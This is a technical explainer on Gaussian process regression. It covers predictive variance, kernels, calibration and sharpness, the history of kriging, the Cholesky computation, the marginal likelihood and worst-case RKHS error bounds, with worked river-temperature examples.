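# Gaussian processes as predictors that report their own uncertainty: predictive variance, active learning and deep kernels

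## Gaussian processes and what makes an error bar good

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it for regression, the task of predicting a continuous quantity at new inputs from measurements at other inputs, such as the temperature of a river between two gauges or the output of a simulation too slow to run at every input. Conditioning the distribution on the measurements gives a prediction at every new input and an exact formula for its variance. That variance is much of the reason people use the method. Since the 2000s, researchers have also put neural networks inside Gaussian processes, hoping to handle images and other complicated inputs without losing the variance. The results have been mixed, and tests have shown that ordinary Gaussian processes can be overconfident too.

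When the error bar is wide, a model can abstain and pass the case to a human expert. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) studies this approach, called selective prediction. Another measurement may also be worth taking where the error bar is wide.

### From one Gaussian variable to a function

A Gaussian distribution can describe one unknown number, such as the temperature of a river at its 2 km mark, with a mean and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If the mean is 15 °C and the variance is 4, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 2 °C, and 95% of the probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, between about 11.1 and 18.9 °C.

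If the temperature at a second point a little downstream has the same mean and variance, and the two temperatures have a correlation ρ of 0.9, an exact reading at the first point also gives information about the second. Garnett (2023) gives the rule in the textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes*. If the reading is z standard deviations above its mean, the mean at the second point rises by ρz standard deviations, and the standard deviation there shrinks from σ to σ√(1 − ρ²). A reading of 17 °C is one standard deviation above the mean, so the second mean rises to 16.8 °C and the second standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.87 °C. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would fall only to 1.73 °C.

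A reading of 12 °C would have narrowed the second distribution by exactly as much as the reading of 17 °C did. Likewise, once a Gaussian process's settings are fixed, its error bars depend on where people measured, not on the values they measured.

An unknown function has infinitely many unknown values, one for each input. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook, define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, "any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian ...". The temperatures at any ten points along the river, or any ten thousand, then follow one joint Gaussian. If the ten points are among the ten thousand, their distribution must be the same as the one obtained by ignoring the other 9,990. This holds automatically as long as a single function supplies all the covariances.

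That function is the kernel, k(x, x′), which gives the prior covariance between the function's values at the inputs x and x′. The kernel and a mean function, which practitioners usually set to zero, together specify the whole process. A kernel must be symmetric, and for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any weights c₁, …, cₙ, the double sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) must not be negative (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). This is because the double sum is the variance of the weighted total c₁f(x₁) + … + cₙf(xₙ), and a variance cannot be negative.

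### Kernels and their hyperparameters

Two kernels will come up repeatedly. For inputs a distance r apart, the squared-exponential kernel is

k(r) = s² exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

and the Matérn-3/2 kernel is

k(r) = s² (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ).

The signal variance s² sets how far the function typically strays from its mean. The lengthscale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function's value can change substantially. Under the squared-exponential kernel the correlation between two values is 0.61 at a distance of one lengthscale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. If the river has a lengthscale of 3 km, the two points with correlation 0.9 lie about 1.4 km apart. A third setting, the noise variance σₙ², belongs to the measurements: each one equals the function's value plus an independent Gaussian error with that variance. These three numbers are the hyperparameters. (Conventions differ. Kanagawa and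 colleagues write γ² where Rasmussen and Williams write 2ℓ², so the same kernel can have two "lengthscales" that differ by a factor of √2.)

The two kernels differ in smoothness. Functions drawn from the squared-exponential kernel have derivatives of every order, while those from the Matérn-3/2 kernel have a first derivative but no second. Their correlations are nearly identical at a distance of two lengthscales, about 0.14 for both, but their error bars differ close to the data. A tenth of a lengthscale from an exact reading, the remaining standard deviation is about 10% of s under the squared-exponential kernel and about 16% under the Matérn-3/2, so the Matérn error bar is over 60% wider with the same data and hyperparameters. The right choice depends on how rough the real function is, which the person fitting the model seldom knows.

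Hyperparameters also affect the error bars. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a squared-exponential process with ℓ = 1, s = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They then fixed the lengthscale at two wrong values and, for each, chose the other two settings to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data given only the hyperparameters. With ℓ = 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005 and the error bars grew rapidly a short distance from each data point. With ℓ = 3, the noise rose to 0.89 and the fit became a slowly varying curve with a lot of scatter around it. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative, although here the data came from the same kind of model as the one being fitted.

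### Prior and posterior

The prior is the distribution over functions before any measurements, and the posterior is the distribution after them. Rasmussen and Williams describe a way to picture the step from one to the other: draw many functions from the prior and discard every one that does not fit the measurements. The remaining functions are draws from the posterior. This procedure would discard nearly all the draws, so people instead compute the posterior with an exact formula for conditioning a joint Gaussian.

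The picture does explain the shape of the error bars. If the measurements are exact, all surviving functions pass through the data points, so the error bar shrinks to zero there and widens in between. If the measurements are noisy, the functions only need to pass near the points. Many lengthscales away from any measurement, the data don't constrain the functions, so the error bar returns to its prior width. The posterior is itself a Gaussian process, with a new mean function and a new kernel.

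### Model uncertainty and observation noise

Suppose the river has s = 2 °C and ℓ = 3 km, and the thermometer has a noise standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A technician takes 100 readings at the 2 km mark and none at the 40 km mark. At 2 km, the posterior standard deviation of the river's temperature is 0.05 °C. The next reading there will still scatter by 0.5 °C, and another ten thousand readings would not change that. At 40 km, the posterior standard deviation is still 2 °C, and a single reading would cut it to 0.49 °C.

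Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the function itself, here 0.05 °C at one mark and 2 °C at the other. Observation noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the 0.5 °C of scatter in each measurement. The variance of a forecast of the river's temperature is the posterior variance of the function, while the variance of a forecast of the next thermometer reading is that plus the noise variance.

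Whether more data removes model uncertainty depends on where the data come from. The usual summary, that more data removes model uncertainty and leaves noise alone, omits this. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. At the first, every label is a fair coin flip that carries no information about anything else. At the second, the label equals a hidden bit. No amount of training data from the first input reduces the uncertainty about the second below one bit, yet one label from the second input removes all of it. In a noisy version, where a small share η of the data lands at the second input, the number of samples needed grows as 1/η. Likewise, no number of the technician's readings at 2 km will narrow the error bar at 40 km.

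The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model can explain as structure what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise. For example, the data that Rasmussen and Williams generated include two neighbouring points with different values. With the lengthscale at 1, the function is almost the same at both points, and noise accounts for the difference. With the lengthscale at 0.3, there is hardly any noise, so the function has to change sharply between them.

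Measuring more variables can also shift the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If some of the thermometer's scatter comes from the hour of the day, recording the hour lets the function account for it. But this also enlarges the input space, leaving more of the function to learn. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, likewise reports that extra features lower the aleatoric part and can raise the epistemic part.

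Bickford Smith and colleagues go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), arguing that the two terms are too few. They find that researchers use "epistemic" for quantities based on densities, information and variances, which need not agree. Gaussian process regression avoids most of this confusion because the epistemic part is the posterior variance of the function and the aleatoric part is the noise variance σₙ². But this split holds only for given hyperparameters, which are usually estimated.

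### Entropy

Rules for choosing data often measure uncertainty by entropy, as an alternative to variance. The entropy of a distribution p is the average of −log p(y) over outcomes y drawn from p. Since −log p(y) is larger for less probable outcomes, entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin flip has an entropy of log 2, which is about 0.69 in natural units (nats), or one bit.

For a Gaussian the calculation is short. The negative log density at y is ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/2σ². The average of (y − μ)² is σ², so the second term averages ½, and the total is

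H = ½ log(2πeσ²).

Entropy therefore grows with the logarithm of the variance, and doubling the standard deviation adds log 2 at any starting value. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, as a Gaussian's is when σ is below about 0.24, so only differences in entropy matter. One reading at the 40 km mark would lower the entropy of the temperature there by 1.42 nats, while a 101st reading at the 2 km mark would lower the entropy there by 0.005. The technician can calculate both reductions before taking either reading, because the variance does not depend on the temperature measured. Active learning, in which a model chooses its own training data, builds on this.

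Bickford Smith and colleagues explain variance and entropy as expected losses under different penalties. Variance is the expected squared error of the best single guess, and entropy is the expected value of −log of the probability that the best probabilistic forecast gave to the outcome. The two always rank single Gaussian predictions in the same order, but they may rank other distributions differently.

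### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

All of these numbers follow from the model's assumptions, which can be wrong. A predictor is calibrated if its stated frequencies match the actual ones, so that its 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time. This definition doesn't specify which cases the 95% is measured over.

The standard statistical definition of an interval's coverage is the fraction of datasets, collected repeatedly from the same true function, for which the interval contains the truth. In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) instead hold the dataset fixed and measure the fraction of inputs at which the interval contains the function's value. They prefer this measure because anyone with a separate test set can check it.

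Prediction intervals can have the right coverage on average over inputs but very poor coverage at a particular input. For example, suppose a function varies gently except for a spike across 5% of its input range, and a model with a long lengthscale smooths the spike away. The model's 95% intervals could contain the true value at 95% of inputs but miss it at the top of the spike in nearly every dataset.

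Perfect calibration is not enough, because a predictor can achieve it by being vague. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulated weather forecast. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws a number μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees μ and forecasts that second Gaussian. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always forecasts a wider Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 2. Another forecaster, borrowed from the meteorologist Hamill, picks at random in each round among three flawed forecasts: one centred too high, one centred too low and one too wide.

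| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Average log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

The three barely differ in the first column of numbers, but they do differ in interval width. Width measures what Gneiting and colleagues call sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast good, because a narrow interval can be in the wrong place.

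The log score is −log of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and it rewards both calibration and sharpness. No forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. The scores of the ideal and climatological forecasters are close to the entropies of their Gaussians, 1.42 and 1.77, as expected for calibrated forecasts.

Pion and Vazquez give a stranger case. The true function is a constant c on the interval from 0 to 1. The model's standard deviation is 1 everywhere, and its predicted mean at x is c plus the x-quantile of a standard Gaussian, so the mean climbs from minus infinity at 0 to plus infinity at 1. The 95% interval contains c exactly when x lies between 0.025 and 0.975, which is 95% of the inputs. Intervals at every other level also have exactly the right coverage, so the model is perfectly calibrated over inputs even though its predictions are poor.

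Uninformative error bars also don't help anyone choose where to measure next or which cases to hand to a person. Someone who gave the river's prior interval, 11.1 to 18.9 °C, at every mark would be calibrated over many rivers drawn from the prior. But the interval would be just as wide at 2 km, after 100 readings, as at 40 km, so the technician would have no reason to go to one rather than the other. Handing cases to a person also requires ranking them from least to most certain, and Rabanser shows that calibration alone cannot fix errors in that ranking.

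## Computing the predictive variance: from ore grades to machine learning, 1941–2006

The error bars in the river example all come from one formula. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between every pair of measured inputs, k∗ the column of kernel values between a new input x∗ and each measured input, and σₙ² the noise variance. The predictive variance at x∗ is

k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k∗

Here I is the identity matrix, the raised −1 denotes a matrix inverse, and the raised T turns the column k∗ into a row, so the product is a single number. Mathematicians, mining engineers and meteorologists derived this formula separately between the 1930s and the 1960s, and machine-learning researchers adopted it in the 1990s.

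### Predicting aircraft and ore

The early work concerned time series. In 1941 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov studied how small the average squared error of a prediction could be when the series has a known mean and known covariances. During the Second World War the American mathematician Norbert Wiener worked out similar equations to predict the movements of enemy aircraft from radar measurements. *The Origins of Kriging* (Cressie, 1990) traces the optimal predictor to the statistician Herman Wold in 1938.

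The solution is short. Write A for K + σₙ²I, which holds the covariances between the noisy measurements y₁, …, yₙ, and take the mean to be zero. The predictor is a weighted sum w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, and its expected squared error is

k(x∗, x∗) − 2wᵀk∗ + wᵀAw

This is smallest when Aw = k∗, so the best weights are w = A⁻¹k∗. Substituting them gives k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀA⁻¹k∗, the formula above. The argument uses only covariances, so the formula gives the expected squared error of the best weighted sum for any process with this kernel, Gaussian or not. But a 95% interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the prediction requires a Gaussian distribution.

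In the 1940s, engineers at South African gold mines estimated the grade of a block of ore by averaging the nearest core samples. In his master's thesis, *A Statistical Approach to Some Mine Valuation and Allied Problems*, the mining engineer Danie Krige (1951) looked for a better way to estimate how much payable ore remained in a mine. Block grades vary much less than the averages of a few cores, so a block with very rich samples is usually poorer than its samples. Krige used regression to pull the estimate back towards the mine's average. For instance, with a weight of 0.4 on the samples and 0.6 on the mine's average, a block whose cores average 20 grams per tonne in a mine averaging 10 gets an estimate of 14.

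Krige and his colleague Ueckermann later predicted grades with a moving average whose weights they chose by what they called an engineering approach. Its predictions almost matched those from regression. But Cressie points out that the method gave no way to compute a standard error, because that requires weights derived from covariances.

The French engineer Georges Matheron supplied those weights in a two-volume treatise of 1962 and 1963. Krige had estimated covariances directly from large amounts of data. Matheron made covariance a function of location, which gives the covariance between sampled and unsampled spots. Plant breeders had used nearly the same predictor in 1936 to predict a plant's genetic value from its measured traits, but their problem involved no locations. Matheron also estimated the unknown mean. He named the method kriging in honour of Krige, although Cressie's judgement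 is that Krige "did not discover kriging". The meteorologist Lev Gandin published an almost identical theory in the Soviet Union in 1963, under the name "optimum interpolation".

### The same formula by conditioning

If the process is Gaussian, the formula gives a whole distribution as well as an average error. The measurements y and the unknown value f∗ at x∗ are then jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The covariance matrix of y is A, the covariances between y and f∗ are k∗, and the variance of f∗ is k(x∗, x∗). Split f∗ into two parts:

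f∗ = k∗ᵀA⁻¹y + e

The covariance between the remainder e and the measurements y is k∗ᵀ − k∗ᵀA⁻¹A, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so e still has mean zero and the same variance once y is known. The weighted sum k∗ᵀA⁻¹y is then a fixed number, so the posterior mean of f∗ is k∗ᵀA⁻¹y and its posterior variance is the variance of e.

Because the two parts are independent, their variances add up to the prior variance k(x∗, x∗). The variance of the weighted sum is k∗ᵀA⁻¹k∗, and subtracting it leaves the variance of e:

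predictive variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀA⁻¹k∗

The subtracted term is the part of the prior variance that the measurements explain. It equals the variance of the posterior mean at x∗ over many datasets drawn from the prior. If the measurements are far from x∗, the posterior mean there is always close to zero, and they explain almost none of the prior variance. Precise measurements near x∗ explain nearly all of it, because the posterior mean then follows the function closely.

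Statisticians gradually saw that this worked outside geography. Rasmussen and Williams, in *Regression*, credit O'Hagan with presenting the general theory in 1978 and applying it to one-dimensional regression. The next large use was in simulation. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, treated the output of a slow computer program as a draw from a random process, so that they could predict its output at new inputs from a few runs. One program they modelled computed the clock asynchronisation in a circuit from the widths of six transistors. Currin, Mitchell and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to the Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, did the same with stationary Gaussian processes, whose kernels depend only on the difference between inputs.

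Such a program always returns the same output for the same input, so the noise variance is zero and the error bar reflects only model uncertainty.

### Two readings by hand

Take the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and signal variance 1, a noise variance of 0.1, and readings at x = 0 and x = 1. The kernel value between the two inputs is exp(−½) = 0.607, so

A = [1.1, 0.607; 0.607, 1.1]

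with a semicolon between the rows. At x = 0.5, the kernel value with each reading is exp(−0.125) = 0.882. A single reading would explain 0.882²/1.1 = 0.708 of the prior variance of 1. Two such readings cannot explain 1.416, which is more than there is. Their values are correlated, so part of what the second tells is already in the first, and the inverse of A corrects for the overlap. For two equal kernel values the calculation reduces to

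2 × 0.882² / (1.1 + 0.607) = 0.913

and the predictive variance at x = 0.5 is 1 − 0.913 = 0.087. A forecast of the next noisy reading there has variance 0.187.

The variance at x = 0, where there is a reading, is also 0.087. The midpoint has no reading, but in this example its two neighbours, each half a lengthscale away, reduce the variance about as much as one noisy reading at the point itself and another a full lengthscale away.

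At x = 3, the kernel value is 0.011 with the reading at 0 and 0.135 with the reading at 1. The two readings reduce the prior variance of 1 by only 0.022, to 0.978. The 95% interval for the function is ±0.58 at x = 0.5 and ±1.94 at x = 3, compared with ±1.96 under the prior.

### The Cholesky algorithm

The algorithm in *Regression* factors A into LLᵀ, where L is a lower-triangular matrix, meaning that all its entries above the diagonal are zero. This factorization, called the Cholesky decomposition, is faster and numerically more stable than inverting A directly, which practitioners avoid for large datasets. A computer can solve a system of equations in L one unknown at a time from the top, because the first equation contains only the first unknown, the second only the first two, and so on.

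The table lists each line of the algorithm and roughly how much computation it takes for n measurements. The last column continues the example at x∗ = 0.5, assuming both readings were 1.

| Line | Calculation | Operations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor A = LLᵀ | n³/6 | L = [1.049, 0; 0.578, 0.875] |
| 2 | Solve Lz = y, then Lᵀα = z | n²/2 each | α = (0.586, 0.586) |
| 3 | Mean = k∗ᵀα | n | 1.034 |
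| 4 | Solve Lv = k∗ | n²/2 | v = (0.841, 0.452) |
| 5 | Variance = k(x∗, x∗) − vᵀv | n | 1 − 0.913 = 0.087 |
| 6 | Log marginal likelihood = −½yᵀα − Σ log Lᵢᵢ − (n/2) log 2π | n | −2.338 |

Lines 1, 2 and 6 run once per dataset, and lines 3 to 5 run again for every new input. With 1,000 measurements, the factorisation takes about 170 million operations. Each prediction takes about 1,000 operations for the mean and 500,000 for the variance. Doubling the dataset multiplies the number of operations by eight for fitting and by four for each variance.

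When two inputs are close together and the noise is zero, two rows of A are almost equal, and rounding errors can make the factorisation fail. The usual remedy is to add a small number, called jitter, to the diagonal. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of Robert Gramacy's textbook on surrogate models, adds about 0.000000015 in its first example, which fits eight exact readings of a sine wave.

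### What changes the variance and what does not

The readings y appear in lines 2, 3 and 6 of the algorithm but not in lines 1, 4 and 5, which compute the variance. If the two readings in the example had been 10 and −10 instead of 1 and 1, the mean at x = 0.5 would have been 0 instead of 1.034, but the variance would still have been 0.087. The variance stays the same even though readings of 10 and −10 are extremely improbable under this model, because they lie about ten standard deviations from the prior mean and the kernel implies that they should be similar.

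The variance does depend on where the readings are taken. With a single reading at x = 0, the variance at x = 0.5 is 0.292. A second reading at x = 0 lowers it only to 0.258, because it only averages out some noise at a point where the variance is already fairly low. A second reading at x = 1 instead lowers it to 0.087.

More data never raise the variance, so long as the hyperparameters stay fixed. A new measurement adds one row to the bottom of the Cholesky factor L and one entry to the bottom of v, and leaves the earlier entries unchanged. Line 5 therefore subtracts one more square from the variance, and a square cannot be negative. In the example, the first entry of v is 0.841, and its square, 0.708, is the variance that the reading at x = 0 explains alone. The second entry is 0.452, and its square, 0.205, is the further variance that the reading at x = 1 explains. Rasmussen and Williams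 set the result as an exercise in *Regression* and warn that it holds for Gaussian process priors with Gaussian noise but not in general.

Far from the data, the kernel values in k∗ go to zero, so the error bar returns to its prior width. In this example, the variance is 98% of the way back to its prior value two lengthscales beyond the last reading. In a straight-line regression, by contrast, the variance would keep growing, because uncertainty about the slope matters more with distance.

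This limit depends on knowing the mean. In Matheron's version of kriging the data must also supply the mean, which adds a term to the variance:

(1 − k∗ᵀA⁻¹**1**)² / (**1**ᵀA⁻¹**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the precision with which the data determine the mean, and the numerator is near zero wherever the weights on the readings already sum to about 1. At x = 0.5 in the example, the extra term is 0.001. At x = 3 it is 0.713, which raises the variance from 0.978 to 1.691. With two readings and an unknown mean, the error bar far from the data is wider than the signal variance alone would suggest. Most machine-learning software fixes the mean at zero or plugs in an estimate, and so leaves this term out.

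### The marginal likelihood

The observed values affect the error bars in one way, through the choice of hyperparameters. The usual method picks those that maximise the marginal likelihood, whose logarithm line 6 computes:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀA⁻¹y − ½ log |A| − (n/2) log 2π

where |A| is the determinant of A. This is just the log density of the measurements under a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance A.

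The first term measures data fit. It falls when the readings are large compared with the variances in A, or when readings differ although A gives them a high correlation. The second term penalises complexity through the determinant, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible datasets. A short lengthscale allows almost any combination of values, so each one gets less probability. A long lengthscale concentrates probability on datasets with similar values at neighbouring inputs, so the density is higher when the readings fit that pattern. The third term depends only on the number of measurements.

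The table shows the trade-off in the two-reading example. It compares lengthscales of 1 and 0.3 when the readings agree (1 and 1) and when they disagree (1 and −1), with the other hyperparameters unchanged.

| Readings | Lengthscale | Data-fit term | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood | Variance at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | −0.586 | +0.086 | −2.338 | 0.087 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.3 | −0.906 | −0.095 | −2.839 | 0.887 |
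| 1 and −1 | 1 | −2.026 | +0.086 | −3.778 | 0.087 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.3 | −0.912 | −0.095 | −2.845 | 0.887 |

When the readings agree, the longer lengthscale has both the better fit and the smaller complexity penalty. When they disagree, it fits so badly that the shorter one has the higher marginal likelihood despite its larger penalty. Choosing between the two by marginal likelihood therefore gives a variance at the midpoint of 0.087 when the readings agree and 0.887 when they disagree, even though the two inputs are the same.

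A new measurement can therefore raise the reported variance if the person refits the hyperparameters. With only the reading at x = 0, the marginal likelihood is the same for every lengthscale, so someone might assume a lengthscale of 1 and report a variance of 0.292 at x = 0.5. If the second reading is −1, they would switch to a lengthscale of 0.3 and report 0.887. The evidence for the switch is thin, since the second reading is only about 2.5 times as likely under the shorter lengthscale.

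Machine learning researchers adopted the method in this form. The statistician Radford Neal remarked that people had largely ignored Gaussian processes as general-purpose regression models, and his work on infinitely large neural networks revived interest in them. In *Gaussian Processes for Regression* (1996), Williams and Rasmussen set the hyperparameters by maximising the likelihood using its exact derivatives, which also took on the order of n³ operations to compute. They found that the search sometimes stopped at a local optimum and advised starting it from several random points. They considered a few hundred data points feasible on the workstations of the time.

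Geostatisticians had mostly worked in two or three dimensions. Williams and Rasmussen gave every input its own lengthscale, so that the fitted values would show which inputs mattered. They tested this on a simulated robot arm, predicting the hand's position from two joint angles. The data had 200 training examples and six inputs: the two angles, a noisy copy of each, and two columns of pure noise. For one of the two hand coordinates, the fitted lengthscales were about 2 for the real angles, 4 and 38 for the noisy copies, and more than 600 for the noise columns, which therefore had almost no effect on the predictions. The model's error on 200 test examples was 1.138, against 1.098 for Neal's Bayesian neural network, on a scale where 1.0 is the theoretical minimum.

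Maximising the likelihood treats the hyperparameters it selects as certain. Williams and Rasmussen also tried averaging over hyperparameters, by drawing 200 settings from the posterior distribution with Hybrid Monte Carlo, a simulation method, and mixing the 200 resulting predictions. The variance of such a mixture is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means, so it depends on the observed values. In the two-reading example, if the two lengthscales are equally probable beforehand and the readings are 1 and −1, the lengthscale of 0.3 has a posterior probability of 0.72. The mixture's variance at the midpoint is then 0.66, between the 0.087 and 0.887 of the separate models. On the robot arm, averaging gave similar errors to maximising.

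These comparisons scored only the predictions, so they did not test the variances. The 2006 textbook also scored variances, using data from a real robot arm. The task was to predict the torque at one joint from the position, velocity and acceleration of all seven joints, 21 inputs in total. With 44,484 training examples, the exact algorithm would have needed 16 gigabytes to store A and about 15 trillion operations to factorise it once, so Rasmussen and Williams used an approximation built on 4,096 of the examples.

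| Method | Squared error, as a fraction of the target variance | Log loss relative to a trivial forecast (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.075 | −1.29 |
| Locally weighted regression | 0.040 | none reported |
| Gaussian process | 0.011 | −2.25 |

The log loss is the average log score from the previous section, minus the score of a forecaster who always gives the mean and variance of the training data. The Gaussian process is clearly better on both measures, but its log loss is not evidence that its error bars were wide in the right places. A forecaster who made the same predictions with one constant error bar of the correct average size would have a relative log loss of ½ log(0.011), which is −2.25. The same calculation for linear regression, whose error bars are nearly constant, gives −1.30.

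## Why the predictive variance was trusted: the guarantees when the kernel is right

Much of the trust in the predictive variance came from theory rather than from comparisons like the one on the robot arm. The arguments for trusting it are three theorems and a rule of thumb about overfitting, and each depends on some condition on the kernel.

### Functions drawn from the prior

Suppose the true function is a draw from the Gaussian process prior, and the model has the true hyperparameters. Then the 95% interval contains the function's value exactly 95% of the time. The proof takes three lines:

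1. Given the measurements y, the function's value at x∗ is Gaussian, with the posterior mean m and the predictive variance v.
2. A Gaussian variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.95, so the interval m ± 1.96√v contains the value with probability 0.95.
3. This probability is the same for every y, so it is still 0.95 after averaging over all the datasets the model could produce.

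The first line still holds when someone picks each input after seeing the earlier readings. This matters for any method that chooses its own data, and Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) rely on it in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*.

The 95% applies to one input at a time. Intervals that contain the function at all of 1,000 inputs with 95% probability have to be wider. A Gaussian variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−c²/2), so the chance that this happens at one or more inputs is at most 1,000 times that. Setting this bound to 5% gives c = 4.45 in place of 1.96. This is more than necessary, because the calculation ignores the correlation between function values at neighbouring inputs.

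The 95% is also an average over functions, so the coverage for a particular function can differ. Suppose the river's temperature at some mark has a prior mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and a technician takes one reading with a thermometer whose noise standard deviation is also 2 °C. The posterior mean is halfway between the reading and 15 °C, and the 95% interval extends 2.77 °C either side. If the true temperature is 15 °C, the interval contains it in 99.4% of repeated readings. If the true temperature is 19 °C, the interval contains it in only 78%, because the prior pulls the estimate down by 2 °C on average. Averaged over true temperatures drawn from the prior, the coverage is exactly 95%.

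The argument therefore applies to someone predicting many functions that the prior describes well. Kanagawa and colleagues warn that the interval will not be well calibrated if the function is not a draw from the prior, because the interval's width does not depend on the observed values. So they recommend choosing the kernel or its hyperparameters from the data.

### The largest possible error

Approximation theorists, who study how closely simple functions can match complicated ones, use the same formula without probability. They treat the unknown function as fixed and assume a limit on its norm, a number that measures its complexity.

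The kernel defines the norm. Hold one input of the kernel at z, and k(·, z) is a bump centred on z. Now add several bumps with weights:

f(x) = a₁k(x, z₁) + … + aₘk(x, zₘ)

For a function f = Σᵢ aᵢk(zᵢ, ·), the squared norm ‖f‖² is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ). The kernel's function space, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, consists of all such functions and their limits.

The norm grows with both the size and the roughness of a function. Under the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and signal variance 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Any function in the space that equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1 has a norm of at least 1.12. If it equals 1 at one of these inputs and −1 at the other, its norm is at least 2.25. If the two inputs are 0.1 apart instead, its norm is at least 20. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel on an interval, the squared norm is, up to constant factors, the integral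 of the squares of the function, its slope and its second derivative.

The proof of the error bound also needs an inner product between functions. For two sums of bumps, f with weights aᵢ at zᵢ and g with weights bⱼ at uⱼ, it is the double sum of aᵢbⱼk(zᵢ, uⱼ). If g is a single bump at x with weight 1, this reduces to the sum of aᵢk(zᵢ, x), which is f(x). The space is called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space because the inner product with a bump at x reproduces the function's value there.

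With exact readings, the prediction at x∗ is w₁f(x₁) + … + wₙf(xₙ), with w = K⁻¹k∗. The prediction error is then the inner product of f with the function

r = k(·, x∗) − w₁k(·, x₁) − … − wₙk(·, xₙ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits an inner product to the product of the two norms, so the error is at most ‖f‖ times ‖r‖. Multiplying out the squared norm of r gives

‖r‖² = k(x∗, x∗) − 2wᵀk∗ + wᵀKw

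This is the expected squared error that the kriging weights minimise, and with those weights it equals the predictive variance. Therefore

|f(x∗) − prediction| ≤ ‖f‖ × posterior standard deviation

The two sides are equal when f is a multiple of r. The posterior standard deviation at x∗ is therefore the largest error there over all functions with a norm of 1 or less. The function with this error is zero at every measured input, so the prediction is zero everywhere and the error at x∗ is the function's value there.

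With exact readings at 0 and 1, the standard deviation at x = 0.5 is 0.175, so a function of norm 3 can differ from the prediction there by at most 0.52. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives a version of this limit that the readings can tighten, by replacing ‖f‖² with ‖f‖² minus the squared norm of the fitted function. The limit falls to 0.49 if both readings are 1, and to 0.35 if they are 1 and −1, because fitting opposite readings takes a function of larger norm and leaves less of the permitted norm for the error between them.

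Kanagawa and colleagues extend the identity to noisy readings. The largest error in predicting a new reading at an unmeasured input is the square root of the predictive variance plus the noise variance. This maximum is over all functions f and measurement errors for which ‖f‖² plus the sum of the squared errors, each divided by σₙ², is at most 1. The sum includes the error in the new reading. On real data each reading typically adds about 1 to the combined total, so after 100 readings the guaranteed limit on the prediction error is about 10 standard deviations, even for a function with a small norm.

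The noise-free bounds go back at least to Wu and Schaback in 1993, according to *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021). Machine-learning researchers were slow to adopt this interpretation of the variance. In *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues still called it "much less widely known" than the match between the two methods' predictions.

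Approximation theory also gives the rate at which the standard deviation shrinks. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel with one input and n equally spaced exact readings, it shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1.5), and no other method using the same readings has a better worst-case rate. With ten inputs the exponent is −0.15, so doubling the number of readings lowers the standard deviation by only about 10%.

### Draws from the prior have infinite norm

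The calibration argument assumes that the function is drawn from the prior, while the worst-case argument assumes that it has finite norm. If the function space is infinite-dimensional, as it is for both the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, a draw from the prior has infinite norm with probability one, so almost no function satisfies both assumptions. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel, for example, the norm includes the second derivative, which draws from the prior do not have.

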